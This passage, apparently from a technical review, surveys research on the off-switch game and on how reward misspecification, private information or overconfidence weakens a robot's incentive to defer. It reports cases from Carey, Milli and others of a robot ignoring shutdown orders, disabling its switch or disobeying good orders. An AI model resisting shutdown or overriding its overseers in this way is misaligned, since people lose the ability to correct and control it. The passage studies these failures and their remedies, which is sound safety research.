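A confident assistant therefore stops asking once it expects even a few wrong answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

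Δ = σ² E[p′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

where p(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, p′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting pays when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions depend strongly on U. They consider it right that this can fail, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

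A robot that infers U by Bayesian IRL becomes more certain as it learns. In the route example, it ends up assigning only about a 0.2% probability to B being better, so it has almost no reason to ask before taking A. The argument that uncertainty protects against error requires the robot's remaining uncertainty to be accurate, which it isn't under misspecification.

### What a wrong model does to deference

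Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that infers a person's reward from their orders and then decides whether to follow each one. They prove that with a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The best robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person makes mistakes, its deference is temporary by design, because once it has learned the true reward, it follows only optimal orders.

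A robot with a wrong model of the reward may disobey good orders. Suppose it assumes that the reward is speed multiplied by an unknown weight. A positive weight would make the fastest pace best and a negative weight the slowest, but no weight makes a medium pace the single best choice, so the robot ignores an order to go at a medium pace. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient at first and still eventually reached the best possible performance.

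A wrong β had no effect on a robot that used the maximum-likelihood reward, because it only rescaled the estimate. But a wrong β could change the actions of a robot that used the posterior mean, because β determines how far the evidence outweighs the prior. The posterior-mean robot is best when the model is correct, but it is more sensitive to this error.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can remove the incentive to defer altogether. In Carey's example, a parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the robot has a sign error in its reward function, so that it calculates 2 + 52θ for a risky action instead of 2 − 52θ:

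| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Its value according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Value of shutting down | 0 | 0 |

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky action best either way. No order can change its choice, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. The combination of a faulty robot and θ = 1 occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the other cases make up for. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and Milli don't apply, because they require the robot to have the correct posterior.

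Other objections don't depend on a faulty reward function. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the machine has private information, it may avoid shutdown in optimal play even if the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a little can make the machine defer less.

Neth adds that a machine may avoid learning. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can favour avoiding information, because the evidence might mislead. Making a robot more cautious could therefore weaken its reason to ask, which is a difficulty for the original proposal.

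### Replies to the objections

Milli and colleagues propose making robots err on the side of obedience. They recommend giving the robot more features than it seems to need, and testing its model during an initial period in which the robot always obeys. For each order in this period, the robot checks whether a reward estimated from that order alone would have led it to the ordered action. If the check fails too often, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations with ten test orders, the check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

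Carey points out that the check relies on other parts of the model. For example, a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action could predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then perform the bad action every time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. They left misspecification to future work. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, come closer to practice by having the robot learn utilities from a person's noisy choices. They confirm that the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch enabled. But they assume that the robot and the person both know the parameters of the prior and the noise, so the result doesn't answer Carey's objection.

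Another reply, which Carey favours, is to ensure shutdown with a small module that overrides the rest of the system, rather than relying on uncertainty. The module would be simple enough to verify. In the example above, a robot with such a module can achieve an average of 0.9 if the human orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys. The problem returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the module works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help, because a robot with the correct reward function would then shut down too.

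*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on the version of the game with private information and gives the machine a small set of separate utilities. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this approach as lexicographic, meaning higher-ranked goals always come first, and notes that it provably meets criteria for accepting correction even without uncertainty about preferences. An error in the learned reward then matters less for shutdown, but the machine still needs a correct test of whether its off switch works.

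*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the off-switch result but stresses that the robot's deference depends on calibrated uncertainty, sufficiently rational human decisions, and having no other source of the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

### What the remedies still assume

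A learner can check whether any of its hypotheses fits the data, which Bayes' rule alone doesn't do. In the route example, one hypothesis predicts about 180 choices of A (give or take 4) and the other about 80 (give or take 7). The observed 140 is far from both, so the check rejects them even though the posterior strongly favours one. Bobu and colleagues use the same principle to estimate confidence, and add that a flexible model may need much more human input before the misfit shows. Even with enough input, the check can only detect errors that affect the predictions. It would not reject a reward that favours doughnuts, for example, because that reward predicts Alice's visits to the shop perfectly.

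Other kinds of evidence, such as corrections or comparisons, can separate hypotheses about the reward that demonstrations cannot. They help most when each kind of evidence has different errors. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes an earlier framework that combines many kinds of feedback but models all of them with a Boltzmann distribution. If people depart from that model in the same way each time, combining the evidence makes the learner more confident but not more accurate.

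*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* itself proposes choosing the policy whose worst loss, over all rewards that fit the feedback, is smallest. Suppose a robot has seen someone carry a cup on a detour, and gives an 80% probability to their protecting a laptop and 20% to their avoiding a colleague. The colleague has since moved, so the robot must choose again:

| Route | Loss if the laptop matters | Loss if the colleague matters | Average loss | Worst loss |
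|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Close to the colleague | 0 | 6 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Long way round both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that minimises the average loss passes close to the colleague, while one that minimises the worst loss takes the long way. The cautious choice protects against either mistake on the list, but it gives no protection if the person was actually avoiding a wet patch of floor and the long way crosses that patch.

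Considering every possible reward can also fail, because it can make the safest policy look dangerous. In a driving simulation, Brown compared three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. A worst-case bound over all allowed reward weights ranked a policy that never crashed below one that deliberately hit other cars, because the safe policy kept to the right lane more than the demonstrator did. The 95% bound from the posterior over rewards ranked all three correctly. Brown's dissertation therefore also develops a way to balance average return against risk under the posterior. But deciding which rewards are plausible requires a model of the demonstrator's behaviour, so this caution depends on the same model whose errors it is meant to guard against.

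Testing the reward before use depends less on that model. Engineers can train new policies on the reward, ideally with several reward networks, and have people judge how the policies behave. This can expose a bad reward even when the posterior shows no uncertainty about it. But the people must be able to recognise bad behaviour, and the tests must resemble the situations the robot will meet. For example, tests without a laptop won't reveal that a robot carries cups over laptops.
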